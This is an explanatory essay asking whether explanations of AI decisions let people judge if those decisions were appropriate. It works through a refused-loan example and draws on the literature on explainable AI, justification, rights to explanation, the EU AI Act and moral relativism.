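# Can an explanation show whether an AI's decision was appropriate?

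## Judging an AI decision from its explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. In this field, an explanation is information about how or why a system reached an output. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) traces the field to the 1970s, when engineers built "expert systems" with so many hand-written rules that users could no longer follow them. Interest revived around 2016, partly because of new European data-protection law and partly because of deep learning, in which a model forms its own internal rules from data. The people who build such a model understand how it was trained but often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer.

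Engineers use explanations to find faults, and regulators use them when certifying products. People often also expect someone who has to approve a decision, or live with it, to be able to judge from the explanation whether the decision was appropriate, meaning that it fit the facts and the standards that apply in that situation. An invented case helps to show what this judgment involves.

### A refused loan

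Nadia applies to a bank in an EU country for a loan of €10,000. The bank uses a model trained on its records of past loans to estimate each applicant's probability of default, and refuses anyone above 8%. Nadia's estimate is 9%. It would have been 6% if she did not send €300 to relatives abroad every month. The model raises her estimate because past customers who made such transfers defaulted somewhat more often. People in Nadia's community see the same habit as a sign of reliability, because they think a woman who has supported her parents every month for years keeps her commitments.

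Nadia says the decision was wrong. She could mean that the prediction was inaccurate, that the bank broke its own rules, or that the rules themselves were bad.

The accuracy of an estimate is hard to establish for one person. A 9% estimated risk of default implies that about 91 in every 100 such applicants would repay, so the estimate could be sound even if Nadia would have repaid. Because the bank turned her down, nobody will find out whether she would have. The bank can check its estimates over many customers, but it sees repayments only from the people it accepted.

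Her community's view is in part a rival prediction, and there is some evidence on it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer lending, took up the question in its *Report on remittance transfers* (2011). It thought regular transfers might show that a sender was able and willing to meet payments, but found the connection unclear. A gap in the transfers, for instance, might only mean that the sender had flown home and handed over the money in person. The bureau then randomly selected 500,000 customers of one money-transfer company, matched about 212,000 of them to credit records, and compared these with a control group of 200,000. The law firm Orrick reports in *CFPB Report Suggests Remittance Transfer History Offers Little Value For Credit Scores* (2014) that transfers were associated with better outcomes among the small group of senders whose credit files were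 too thin to score, but that adding transfers lowered the scores of senders who already had one.

So Nadia's community and her bank could each be right about some senders. The American data do not settle the question for a European bank, because they come from one company's customers in a period of abnormally high unemployment. The credit-union association NAFCU, in *CFPB weighs value of remittance history for credit scores* (2014), also relayed the bureau's caution that the link with late payment may not come from the transfers themselves.

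The bank could have broken its own rules even if the 9% estimate was good. Suppose its lending policy lets staff count only contractual commitments, such as rent and existing loans, against an applicant's income. Nadia's family sees her transfers as a duty, but no contract obliges her to make them. In that case, the bank broke its policy by counting them against her.

The bank could also predict well and apply its policy exactly, but have a bad policy. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues report on the use of remittance histories in credit scoring* (2014) recounts that the CFPB found the predictive value of transfers varied with the country that received them, and warned that a lender who took the destination into account might be discriminating by national origin. Using the destination could therefore make a lender's model more accurate and its decisions unlawful. The law is only one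 source of norms, the shared standards of what people may, must or must not do in a kind of situation. Nadia's community has a norm about supporting parents, and the bank has norms about prudence with depositors' money. Judging whether the bank's rule was right therefore also involves deciding whose norms to apply.

### Two people who have to judge

At least two people need to judge the refusal. The loan officer receives the estimate and acts on it, and Nadia is the decision-subject, the person the bank is deciding about. Both count as users of the explanation, although Nadia never uses the system itself.

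The loan officer and the applicant have different things to lose. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with credit scoring. The officer risks lending to someone who defaults, while the applicant risks being refused a loan she deserves or charged a higher interest rate on it. The officer also handles hundreds of applications and may notice that the model scores people who send money abroad harshly, while Nadia sees only her own application.

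An explanation that serves one user may be useless to another. Beaudouin and colleagues illustrate this with a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow for a cyclist. Investigators need a detailed record of the car's processing, but that record would only hinder the driver, who needs to know immediately that the car has not recognised the cyclist.

### What the bank could tell her

The bank could explain the refusal in several forms. Three are common, and for Nadia they might read as follows.

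- **Feature attribution**, which gives the amount by which each input pushed the output up or down: "Your transfers abroad raised your estimated risk by 3 percentage points, your short credit history raised it by 2, and your steady income lowered it by 2."
- **Counterfactual explanation**, which names a small change in the inputs that would have changed the decision: "If you had sent €100 a month abroad instead of €300, we would have approved the loan."
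- **Written reasons**, in ordinary prose: "We refused your application because regular payments to relatives leave you less money for repayments."

All three are local explanations, which concern a single decision. A global explanation would describe how the model works overall, for example by listing every input it uses and how much each usually counts.

The computer scientist Tim Miller explains how the first two work in a chapter for general readers (*Explainable artificial intelligence*, 2019). Miller imagines a company testing a program that ranks job applicants. To find out whether an applicant's university mattered, an analyst makes 100 copies of the CV, changes only the university's name in each, and runs them all through the program. If the result stays the same, the university was not important for that applicant. A counterfactual method instead searches for a fictitious CV that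 is close to the real one but gets the opposite result. The bank could do the same with Nadia's application, varying the size of her transfers and watching the estimate.

In Miller's story, the company then uses these tools. The first CV belongs to a man, and the factors that counted against him include gymnastics as a hobby. The staff dismiss this as an anomaly. Then they see that a woman with a strong record has missed the shortlist, and that gymnastics and her presidency of a women's technology society both counted against her. After seeing the counterfactual CV, which replaces gymnastics with chess and drops the volunteering, they reject the program.

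The explanations helped the staff there, but the staff also needed a second case to compare with the first, and they already agreed that an employer must not mark women down for being women. There is no such agreement about Nadia's transfers. A loan officer who thinks family support is a drain on income will see the attribution as sensible arithmetic, while Nadia will see it as a penalty for doing her duty. The counterfactual amounts to advice to send her parents less money. The written reason sounds most like a justification, meaning reasons that show the decision was acceptable, but the model may have picked up only a correlation in old records, without taking into account how much money anyone has left at the end of the month.

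### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Many arguments for explanations appeal to trust, a word used for several things. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes trust from reliance and trustworthiness. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system. Reliance is the behaviour of taking the system's recommendation into account when deciding what to do. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of the system that would make trusting it reasonable.

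People's trust in a model often doesn't match how much they rely on it or how well it works. The loan officer may distrust the model but follow it anyway because forty applications are waiting. Another officer may feel complete confidence in a model that has never worked well. People can also rely on a model wrongly, either by following an output that is wrong (overreliance) or by ignoring one that is right (disuse). Many XAI studies nonetheless assume that explanations should raise trust, though Visser and colleagues describe the evidence that they do as mixed and inconclusive. Raising trust is also an odd goal, because if the model has made a mistake about Nadia, a useful explanation should make the officer trust that output less.

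Jacovi and colleagues add that trust is always trust in something in particular, which they call a contract, and that trust in an AI system can't be discussed sensibly until the contract is explicit. Their example is a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, no better than chance. Suppose an explanation shows that it does well on some groups of people and badly on others. The model's overall accuracy has not changed, but a user can now tell when to believe it. They conclude that what passes for trust in a model's correctness is access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its mistakes. In the loan case, the officer may trust the model to pick out likely defaulters, while Nadia may want to trust it not to count her family against her. The model could meet the first contract while routinely breaking the second.

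Researchers do not agree on what "trustworthy" means either. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 papers from two leading conferences on AI ethics and sorts their conceptions of trustworthiness into seven themes. Some researchers consider a system trustworthy if people can see how it works, others if it has performed reliably, however opaque it is. Transparency came up in 21 of the papers and reliability in only three. The reviewers also found researchers confusing trust with trustworthiness when measuring them. To learn about a system, for instance, some asked people how they felt about it or counted how often people agreed with it. Two conferences cannot represent the whole field, but one would expect their papers to use the word with the most care.

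The disagreement also has a deeper cause. Visser and colleagues summarise an influential model of trust between people, which divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence, and integrity, meaning adherence to principles that the *trusting* person finds acceptable. Nadia and the loan officer may accept different principles, so by that definition they could agree on every fact about the AI model, disagree about whether it is trustworthy, and both be right.

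"Ethical" is similarly ambiguous. An ethical lender might be one that treats applicants with the same finances identically, one that avoids burdening any national group, or one that refuses to lend people more than they can repay. Even milder words of approval can have more than one meaning. When Congress told the CFPB to study how transfer histories could "enhance" a consumer's credit score, the bureau pointed out that this could mean raising the score or making it more accurate, and that a more accurate score would be lower for some people.

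### Where the standard comes from

The standard is that a user should be able to tell from an explanation whether a decision was appropriate in the situation. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) gave an early and clear version of it in their position paper, *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* They worried that analysts were blindly accepting AI outputs, even in matters as serious as predicting crime. They wanted systems to supply explanations that analysts could use to check whether a decision rested on rational arguments and avoided steps that conflict with ethical or legal norms.

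They did not test whether analysts can do this. They counted how often words such as "explain" appeared in the proceedings of several research conferences between 2007 and 2016, and which other words appeared near them, and found that different fields meant different things by them. They also said that a user can assess the ethics and fairness of a system only through her own understanding of society's standards, a condition people tend to forget when they repeat the standard. They warned that analysts who have to work out an explanation for themselves may arrive at different ones because their background knowledge differs, so they proposed that the system do the reasoning and present a finished explanation. That might get the loan officer and Nadia to agree on why the model produced 9%, but it would do little to resolve their disagreement over what family support is worth.

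Miller's chapter argues for explainability on grounds of trust and ethics. To show that accuracy is not enough, he supposes that one person in a million needs a certain operation and that a model that is 99% accurate screens a million people. The model would wrongly tell about 10,000 of them that they need surgery, and a specialist who could see why it picked out each patient would catch many of these errors. On ethics, he argues that people should not have to accept being refused a job or parole just because they are told the model is accurate. He also argues that a human overseer can overrule a decision only by understanding why it is wrong, which seems too strong. An officer who learns that Nadia has just paid off another loan, a fact missing from the model's data, has good grounds to overrule the estimate without knowing how the model reached it.

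Miller later changed his position. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposed that decision aids give people evidence for and against the options they are weighing, instead of recommending an answer and justifying it. He still saw a use for explanations in regulation and in decisions made at scale. An early test of the proposal, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), found no improvement in people's decisions and only superficial engagement with the evidence on either side.

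The older standard is still used. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025), which is mainly about something else, includes it almost as a matter of course: for data scientists, a good explanation shows the criteria the model actually used, while for end users, its quality depends on how well they can use it to evaluate the decision.

European law now contains a version of the same expectation. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include systems for assessing individuals' credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply such a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to interpret its output correctly, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and decide, "in any particular situation", to disregard, override or reverse the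 output. The article defines the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It does not specify what would count as a good reason for the loan officer to override an estimate of 9%, or whether a community's view of family duty could be one.

Nadia's bank also does not have to comply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for credit-assessment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 14 concerns the officer, so any right Nadia has to an explanation of her own comes from other rules.

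## Explaining a decision and justifying it

When the bank writes to Nadia that regular payments to relatives leave her less money for repayments, it could be reporting what raised her estimate to 9% or arguing that it was acceptable to refuse her. Philosophers mark this difference by distinguishing a motivating reason, which is what moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act whether or not anyone acted on it.

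In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) give the example of John, who suspects he has caught a blood-borne disease. When a donation van visits his university, he gives blood, knowing that the service will test it and tell him the result. His wish to find out explains why he gave blood but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk. A good reason for an action may also play no part in explaining it. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) imagines a chess player who makes a move because it leaves the board looking balanced. The move happens to be the best available, but the player didn't choose it for that reason.

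A model has no motives in the ordinary sense. The nearest equivalent is whatever in its inputs and calculations produced the output, which a feature attribution is meant to show. Normative reasons for refusing Nadia a loan would be different. One might be that a bank owes it to its depositors to lend prudently, or that a loan she can't repay would leave her worse off. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* and note that some situations call for a justification, not an explanation.

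### The case for justifying without explaining

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue that people affected by automated decisions need a justification much more than an explanation.

1. Trust does not require understanding. People trust paracetamol, although researchers still don't fully know how it relieves pain, because they trust the trials and the agencies behind it.
2. Understanding does not guarantee trust. Imagine a simple, transparent program that ranks patients for organ transplants on sensible grounds, except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. Learning how it works would make people trust it less.
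3. The usual explanation methods can't supply the motivating reasons of a complex model.
4. Whether a decision is morally acceptable depends on normative reasons. A US appeals court asks whether a trial judge's written reasons are sound, and doesn't investigate what really moved the judge.
5. People can find normative reasons without opening the model, by examining the benefits and harms of its decisions and the process that led to them.

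They conclude that a model that is both reliable and justifiable can be trusted even if nobody can explain it.

The third step relies on how methods such as LIME work. LIME takes one applicant, Steve, who was refused a loan, and builds a simple formula that gives the same result for him. It then reports how much weight the formula gives to his income, debts and so on. The formula approximates the AI only near Steve's case, as a straight line approximates a curve near one point, so its weights won't fit another applicant, Stacey. Babic and colleagues therefore call the result a rationalisation. That seems too quick, because Steve is asking about his own refusal, and a formula that fails for Stacey could still be accurate about him.

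To show what a justification would look like, they describe a program that has placed a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney transplant. One would compare his need, his chances of a successful operation and the healthy years he could expect with those of other patients. One might also insist that race and religion never enter into the decision, whatever the consequences. In an extreme version of the case, the first fifty patients are white, in their fifties and in poor health, while the other fifty, including Tom in 57th place, are Black, in their twenties and in good health. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify that order, unless perhaps the hospital drew it at random. Even then, they think a lottery might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency but wrong for kidneys in ordinary circumstances.

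Much therefore depends on what counts as an acceptable justification, which they leave partly open. They say Tom's place in the queue has to fit society's moral commitments, but they deny that majority opinion settles what is right, because slavery was wrong however many people supported it. In Nadia's case, a justification would at least get the argument onto the right subject, but the argument would continue, because the bank could satisfy people who put prudence first with a justification that her community would reject.

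Another of their examples suggests that justifying a decision can itself require an explanation. A health service decides to treat the sickest flu patients first, then finds that it is four times as likely to turn away a Black patient as a white one. The policy may be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the service is failing to detect illness in Black patients. Telling which is true requires an explanation of why the pattern arose, though that explanation would come from examining patients rather than a model.

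### Do the reasons have to be the real ones?

Critics reply that a justification proves little unless the reasons it gives are the ones that led to the decision. Robbins points out that nobody would ask his chess player for advice on the next move. In his more serious example, an algorithm labels someone a dangerous criminal because of the person's race. Even if the label is correct and there are good reasons for it, a judge who knew it was based on race ought to reject it.

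Babic and colleagues concede part of this. They accept that an appeals court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe, and that decision makers can give false justifications or use them merely to placate people. Their kidney example raises a further problem for their view. A hospital can't show that race played no part in a decision just by pointing to a queue that looks fair. It has to know what went into the ranking, including whether another input, such as an address, acted as a proxy for race.

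They answer the chess player example by requiring a model to be reliable as well as justifiable, since someone who chose moves for their looks would soon start losing games. But this works only where there is an outcome to check, like the result of a game, and nobody records which refusals were appropriate. The harder it is to check outcomes, the more a user depends on knowing which reasons led to the decision, and so on the explanation's faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what actually produced the output.

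Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, observes that someone can accept all the facts behind a decision and still object to the reasoning, but only if she knows what the reasoning was. Suppose the bank justifies its refusal by saying that it doesn't lend above 8% risk, because defaults hurt borrowers and depositors alike. Nadia might agree with all of this and still not know that her transfers had made the difference, so if the bank's own policy forbids counting them, she couldn't point that out.

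### Which decisions need an explanation

Although Robbins cares about real reasons, he objects to the principle, popular with companies and public bodies, that AI should be explicable. He thinks the requirement should apply to particular decisions, depending on the harm they could cause. He asks his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but when she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why, he lets it pass because nobody got hurt. It would be a mistake to demand that children be explicable in general, and he thinks the same of AI.

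Many uses of AI therefore need no explanation. A bank's fraud detector can block a card without giving reasons, because the customer can confirm that she made the payment. A program that flags a suspicious mole leads only to a biopsy, and doctors find it hard to say what a malignant mole looks like anyway. Robbins also describes a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and 30 seconds faster on average. He says it can't cause harm, since a call it misses would have gone no better without it. But he acknowledges in a note that operators might start to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the program reports one. So low-risk uses are harder to identify than they look, as he also admits.

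A refused loan is one of his examples of a decision that does need explaining. He concludes that a bank shouldn't use opaque machine learning to make loan decisions, and that if it wants to automate them, it should use rules that people have written down.

Part of his argument is a "catch", named after Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*. An explanation helps only someone who can tell acceptable considerations from unacceptable ones. If a program refuses an applicant a loan because she is short and most people in her neighbourhood have dark skin, a loan officer who sees that explanation can overrule the refusal, because the officer already knows that neither fact should count. But if the officer knows which considerations are acceptable, such as the applicant's debts and savings, the bank could have written those into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning.

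Babic and colleagues answer that knowing which considerations should count is different from knowing how much each should count. A law school could agree to look only at college grades and an admission test, and still need a model to find the combination that identifies the most talented students. People can also recognise a bad consideration without having a list of good ones. For example, they can see that height shouldn't affect a lending decision even if they have never thought about it before. Robbins himself allows that some considerations are hard to classify immediately. If a diagnostic program relied on patients' eye colour, doctors would have to test whether eye colour really was correlated with the disease.

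These replies defend machine learning, but the officer still can't learn from an explanation what ought to count. As with the eye colour, the officer can't tell just by looking whether Nadia's transfers are a sensible consideration. Research could show whether they predict default, but not whether a bank may hold them against her if they do.

### Norms that the explanation leaves out

People easily overlook the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it when they all share the relevant norm. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, discusses a competent job applicant whom an algorithm rejects. If the explanation is that the rejection correlated with her ethnicity, most people would see at once that she had been wronged. If the explanation is instead that she had left her earlier jobs quickly, and that a man with a very similar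 CV who had stayed longer was hired, many would be unconcerned.

Both explanations report a correlation between a fact about the applicant and the outcome. Neither includes the rule that an employer may consider how long people stay in their jobs but not their ethnicity. Readers supply that rule themselves, and because nearly all of them accept it, the explanation alone can seem to show that the decision was unjust.

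Some objections go beyond the choice of features. Kasirzadeh imagines an institution whose members think that the applicant's dignity matters to the decision and that no number can represent it. They would reject any explanation in terms of measured features, however accurate. Others might object that the company defined a good employee as one who stays a long time, or that it judged the applicant from data about other people. Kasirzadeh wants explanations of important decisions to cover such choices too, including the mathematics used to represent the problem. People would then have more to evaluate, but they would still rely on their own norms, which vary by situation and culture.

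### Explanations for acting and objecting

Even if an explanation can't settle whether a decision was appropriate, people may need it for other purposes. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him the charge. It then turns to Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a complex, proprietary model to score teachers and used the scores in deciding whom to fire. Teachers could find nobody to explain the results. After some of her colleagues lost their jobs, Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it couldn't explain.

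Vredenburgh argues that these people lack "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests and values to decision makers and to pursue them within an institution. This involves having some say in the rules, planning around them, and holding decision makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. Nadia would need to know that her transfers counted against her before she could tell the bank what they mean in her family, decide whether to change them, or show that the bank had broken its policy.

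An interest like this doesn't automatically create a right, because rights restrict what decision makers may do. On the account Vredenburgh adopts, a right must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. She applies the right only in hierarchical institutions, public or private, that people can't realistically avoid.

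Vredenburgh wants institutions to provide causal explanations and also what she calls normative explanations, which amount to justifications. She therefore agrees with Babic, Cohen and Savulescu that institutions should justify their decisions, but she thinks people need causal information as well. She also proposes that experts explain, free of charge, how a system treats the population as a whole, to help people who couldn't interpret such information themselves.

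Other philosophers doubt that there is such a general right. Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) argue that explanations serve self-advocacy only if they are truthful and open to independent checking. They also argue that requiring such explanations makes decisions less accurate in settings where nobody can set the criteria for a good decision in advance and decision makers have to discover them. They conclude that self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right, although legality, fairness or trust may still justify demanding an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that the right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation.

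The accuracy objection applies to Nadia only in part. Telling her afterwards that her transfers counted wouldn't make the estimate less accurate. Accuracy would suffer if the bank had to switch to a simpler, less accurate model to tell her so truthfully. Sometimes, too, a person who doubts a decision needs something other than an explanation. Shen and colleagues give the example of someone convinced that a voice-based covid test is wrong, who needs a conventional test more than an account of which features of her voice the program used.

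### Trust or autonomy

Defenders of explanations also disagree about what explanations are for. On the trust-based view, explanations give the people affected by a decision good grounds for trusting it. On the autonomy-based view, they let the person using a system keep control over whether to follow it. Robbins takes the autonomy-based view. When a system recommends refusing a loan, he would give the explanation to the loan officer, because the applicant can't tell whether her debt-to-income ratio was high enough to justify the refusal.

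Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, defend the trust-based view. Companies use people's data in ways those people can't predict when they consent, so the consent is incomplete unless they have some assurance that the company deserves trust. A company's readiness to explain its decisions afterwards helps provide that assurance. Kim and Routledge discuss a married couple who applied for the Apple Card in 2019. The couple filed joint tax returns and the wife had the higher credit score, but the husband got a credit limit twenty times hers. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Apple's partner Goldman Sachs said it did not base decisions on gender. Kim and Routledge think the wife should have received an explanation of what produced her own limit.

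*The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) argues that both views are right and that institutions owe explanations to both officers and applicants. Cheon uses "trust" to mean trust that is deserved. To deserve it, someone must be competent and must treat others' reliance on them as a reason to act accordingly. A machine can't treat reliance as a reason, so Cheon applies the test to the whole arrangement of designers, operators, software and regulators.

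Cheon agrees with Babic, Cohen and Savulescu that people can trust a pill without knowing how it works, as long as it is safe and effective and they know when to take it. Cheon thinks loans and jobs are different because people expect a fair process as well as good results, and nobody can check whether an opaque process is fair. The claim that nobody can check is overstated. Buijsman recounts the philosopher Maya Krishnan's argument that an auditor can detect bias by comparing outcomes across groups, without any explanation of the model. But Nadia couldn't learn from that comparison whether the bank had treated her properly.

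Other duties can also outweigh the duty to explain, for instance when a less explainable program makes more accurate diagnoses. Cheon rejects Robbins's reason for leaving out the applicant. An applicant who lacks the background to evaluate her debt ratio may still need the explanation, even though it isn't enough for her. Cheon thus defends explanations without assuming that they always enable the recipient to judge the decision.

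### A higher standard for machines?

Opponents complain that this holds AI to a higher standard than people. Buijsman attributes a well-known version of this objection to the philosopher Alex John London, who pointed out in 2019 that doctors have often used treatments without understanding why they work. London argued that preferring an explainable program to a more accurate one could leave patients undiagnosed. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu add that people often don't know their own real reasons, so the human mind is also much like a black box.

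The complaint doesn't apply to Robbins or Vredenburgh. Robbins thinks a refused loan needs an explanation whoever refuses it. Vredenburgh's argument covers any opaque institution with the right kind of power, including one that uses no algorithms, such as Kafka's court. Cordasco and Véliz take the opposing side but are equally consistent, since they find the same conflict between explanation and accuracy when people make the decisions.

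People who say accuracy is enough may be asking less of machines than of humans. Robbins imagines the world's best heart surgeon leaving a sponge inside a patient. A nurse who asked why would not be satisfied to hear that it must have been right because the best surgeon did it.

The complaint is stronger against someone who demands a complete account of a model's calculations but accepts a two-sentence explanation from a loan officer. The officer may have disliked Nadia's accent and thought of a respectable reason afterwards. Buijsman replies that colleagues can still evaluate the officer's stated reason. He adds that people probably wouldn't bother to explain important decisions if doing so didn't improve them, though this is a guess about how the practice arose.

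A better reply is that the officer who gives the reason also made the decision. Nadia's lawyer could ask the officer how she treats customers who spend €300 a month on golf, and the officer's manager could discipline her for lying. When a model produces the estimate and an officer or a chatbot writes the reason afterwards, questioning the writer reveals something about the model only if the explanation is faithful.

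Buijsman's own solution is to keep the opaque system away from the decision that needs explaining. He describes a health insurer whose software automatically pays claims that score high enough. An employee evaluates all the others without AI, so a person can always explain a rejection. In a breast-screening study in Sweden, a radiologist and an AI system assessed women independently, and either could refer a woman for further tests.

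A bank could likewise let its model approve loans and send every application it doesn't approve to an officer who hasn't seen the model's estimate. The officer would still know that the model hadn't approved Nadia, and that might influence her. But Nadia would be dealing with the person who made the decision, and could argue with her about what the transfers mean.

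## Standards that vary by situation and culture

Nadia and the loan officer may agree on every fact about the transfers and still disagree about the refusal. People tend to attribute such disagreements to culture, or to say that ethics depends on the situation. These remarks conflate three claims: that groups hold different norms, that one principle can require different things in different circumstances, and that moral truth itself depends on the group. Each claim has different consequences for judging a decision from its explanation.

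### Norms, circumstances and truth

The claim that groups hold different norms is a factual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) calls its strong form descriptive moral relativism, the view that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality and that their disagreements matter more than whatever they agree on. Even when two societies disagree, one may be mistaken. An officer who reads an explanation therefore can't assume that the applicant will draw the same conclusion from it, but there may still be a correct conclusion.

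One principle can also require different actions in different circumstances. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) gives the example of Jack, who ought to drive on the left in England, and Mary, who ought to drive on the right in France. Both follow the principle that people should drive on the side that law and custom require. Harman adds that different customs about family responsibility may work the same way. Nadia may owe her parents money every month because they planned their old age around her support, while the officer does not owe her parents this because they have pensions. A single principle about not letting down people who depend on you could cover both women. To judge a decision in such a case, a user needs more facts about the circumstances than a list of the model's inputs usually provides, but those facts could settle whether the decision was appropriate.

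Metaethical relativism is the claim that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to a group's traditions, convictions or practices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses polygamy to show how this differs from Harman's driving example. Someone who judges practices by their consequences might approve of polygamy in a society where it does good and condemn it in one where it does harm, and both judgments could be true for everyone. A relativist might say instead that "polygamy is right" is true relative to one society and false relative to the other, because the two have different fundamental values. If morality works like that, a user who knows everything about a decision still has to ask whose standard applies, and two users could reach opposite verdicts without either being mistaken.

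It can be hard to tell which kind of variation causes a dispute. Wong (1998) notes in *Descriptive relativism* that societies may seem to differ in their values when they are applying the same values under different conditions. Relativists reply that this can't explain every dispute, such as those over eating animals or over sacrificing one innocent person for the sake of a hundred. The dispute about Nadia could be of either sort. Her community and the bank may both value reliability but disagree about whether monthly transfers are a sign of it, which research could help to settle. Or they may rank family duty and financial prudence differently, in which case research on defaults won't settle the disagreement. The community may also be divided, since some of Nadia's cousins may think she sends too much. Only surveys can show how far the norms of whole groups differ.

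### Features that change sides

Even within a single culture, a fact can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy bases his view of ethics, called particularism, on this idea, and sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for someone who wants to protest against the law. Dancy thinks the same is true of reasons of every kind, including reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know that a drug is making red things look blue to you and blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

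Most people who think morality consists of principles mean either absolute or contributory principles. Under an absolute principle, every act of some type, such as breaking a promise, is wrong overall. Under a contributory principle, breaking a promise always counts against an act, but other considerations may outweigh it. Dancy argues that moral thought needs neither. A Harvard course handout, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), collects some of his cases. I normally have a reason to return a book to you if I borrowed it from you, but not if you stole it from the library. I normally have a reason to keep a promise, but not if I made it under duress.

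In the promise case, Dancy separates the reason from the conditions that allow it to be one. My promise gives me a reason to do what I promised only if I made it without duress. Dancy calls the absence of duress an "enabling condition", not a further reason to keep the promise.

A feature attribution leaves such conditions out. A reader could mistake Nadia's, which gives points for transfers, credit history and income, for a list of considerations for and against lending to her. But suppose she sends the €300 because a moneylender abroad is threatening her family. Her regular payments would then be weak evidence of her reliability, yet the attribution would be the same, because the threat isn't in the bank's data. The attribution could be perfectly accurate about the model and still show only which way the transfers moved the estimate, not which way they ought to count. This would be true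 even of a complex model, which may let one feature raise one applicant's estimate and lower another's, much as Dancy describes.

Particularists think people can use other cases to help them judge a new one. Dancy says that experience of other cases shows how a feature might matter in a new case, but never how it must. On his view, a user would learn more from seeing similar applicants alongside Nadia than from a longer list of her own features. In Miller's story about the CVs, the staff saw the problem only when they had a second applicant to compare.

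Dancy's opponents, the generalists, agree that details matter. In *Ethics without Principles*, a review of Dancy's book, Chappell (2005) observes that "circumstances alter cases" is a platitude and that particularism has to amount to more than that. Generalists argue that reasons can vary and still follow rules. One of their replies is to state the reason for an act more fully, for example as having *freely* promised to do something that *isn't immoral*. Dancy objects that such additions may never end, and that the fuller statement guarantees only that it contains a reason somewhere. The handout answers that it is hard to think of more than three or four conditions for any of Dancy's examples. If so, an explanation could include them all.

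The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives Kant as a model for this. He arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when pursuing it is consistent with the moral law, so a principle specifies when happiness matters and when it doesn't. The entry also reports the philosopher Selim Berker's objection to particularism. Particularists deny that any finite formula takes people from the reasons in a case to a verdict, and Berker argues that without one it is unclear what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of anything. Another critic's paper, *Ethics without reasons?*, contends that Dancy's examples all involve reasons that aren't ultimate, and that some considerations always count the same way. For instance, the fact that an act makes an animal suffer seems always to count against it.

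The generalists have the better case on lending, because a bank decides thousands of applications and its customers need to know in advance what will count. Robbins, who proposes that banks use rules written by people, also assumes that somebody can write down the conditions under which each feature of an application counts. But even on the generalists' view, a list of features doesn't show whether a refusal was appropriate unless it includes those conditions.

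### Truth relative to a group

Harman argues that people can be subject to different moral demands with no deeper shared demand to account for the difference. He holds that a moral demand applies to someone only if she accepts it, or fails to accept it only through ignorance of the facts, poor reasoning or a mental defect such as irrationality. He also holds that people with none of these failings can still differ in the most basic demands they accept. His example comes from Richard Brandt, a philosopher who studied the ethics of the Hopi, a Native American people. A typical middle-class American accepts a strong demand not to make animals suffer needlessly. On Brandt's description, a typical Hopi did not, and Harman thinks neither ignorance nor confusion explains the difference.

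Harman compares "wrong" with "tall". George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall, period. In the same way, an act is wrong only in relation to some set of moral demands. Harman concludes that judging people by a morality they don't accept is a misuse of language. Nadia could tell the officer that the refusal was wrong by her community's standards, and the officer could agree and still refuse her. But if the officer grew up in that community and accepts both its morality and the bank's, Harman allows that two conflicting verdicts on the officer could both be true.

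Many philosophers reject the first step of the argument because they think a moral demand can apply to people who have no motive to follow it.

David Wong defends a more limited relativism. The general doctrine, as stated in *Moral relativism* (Wong 1998), is that there is no single true or most justified morality. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wong also thinks human nature rules out many moralities. In his view, morality exists to promote cooperation and to help individuals flourish. Because people are partly self-interested, any adequate morality must value returning good for good. It must also leave room for personal ties, because people develop as agents through close relationships such as those in a family.

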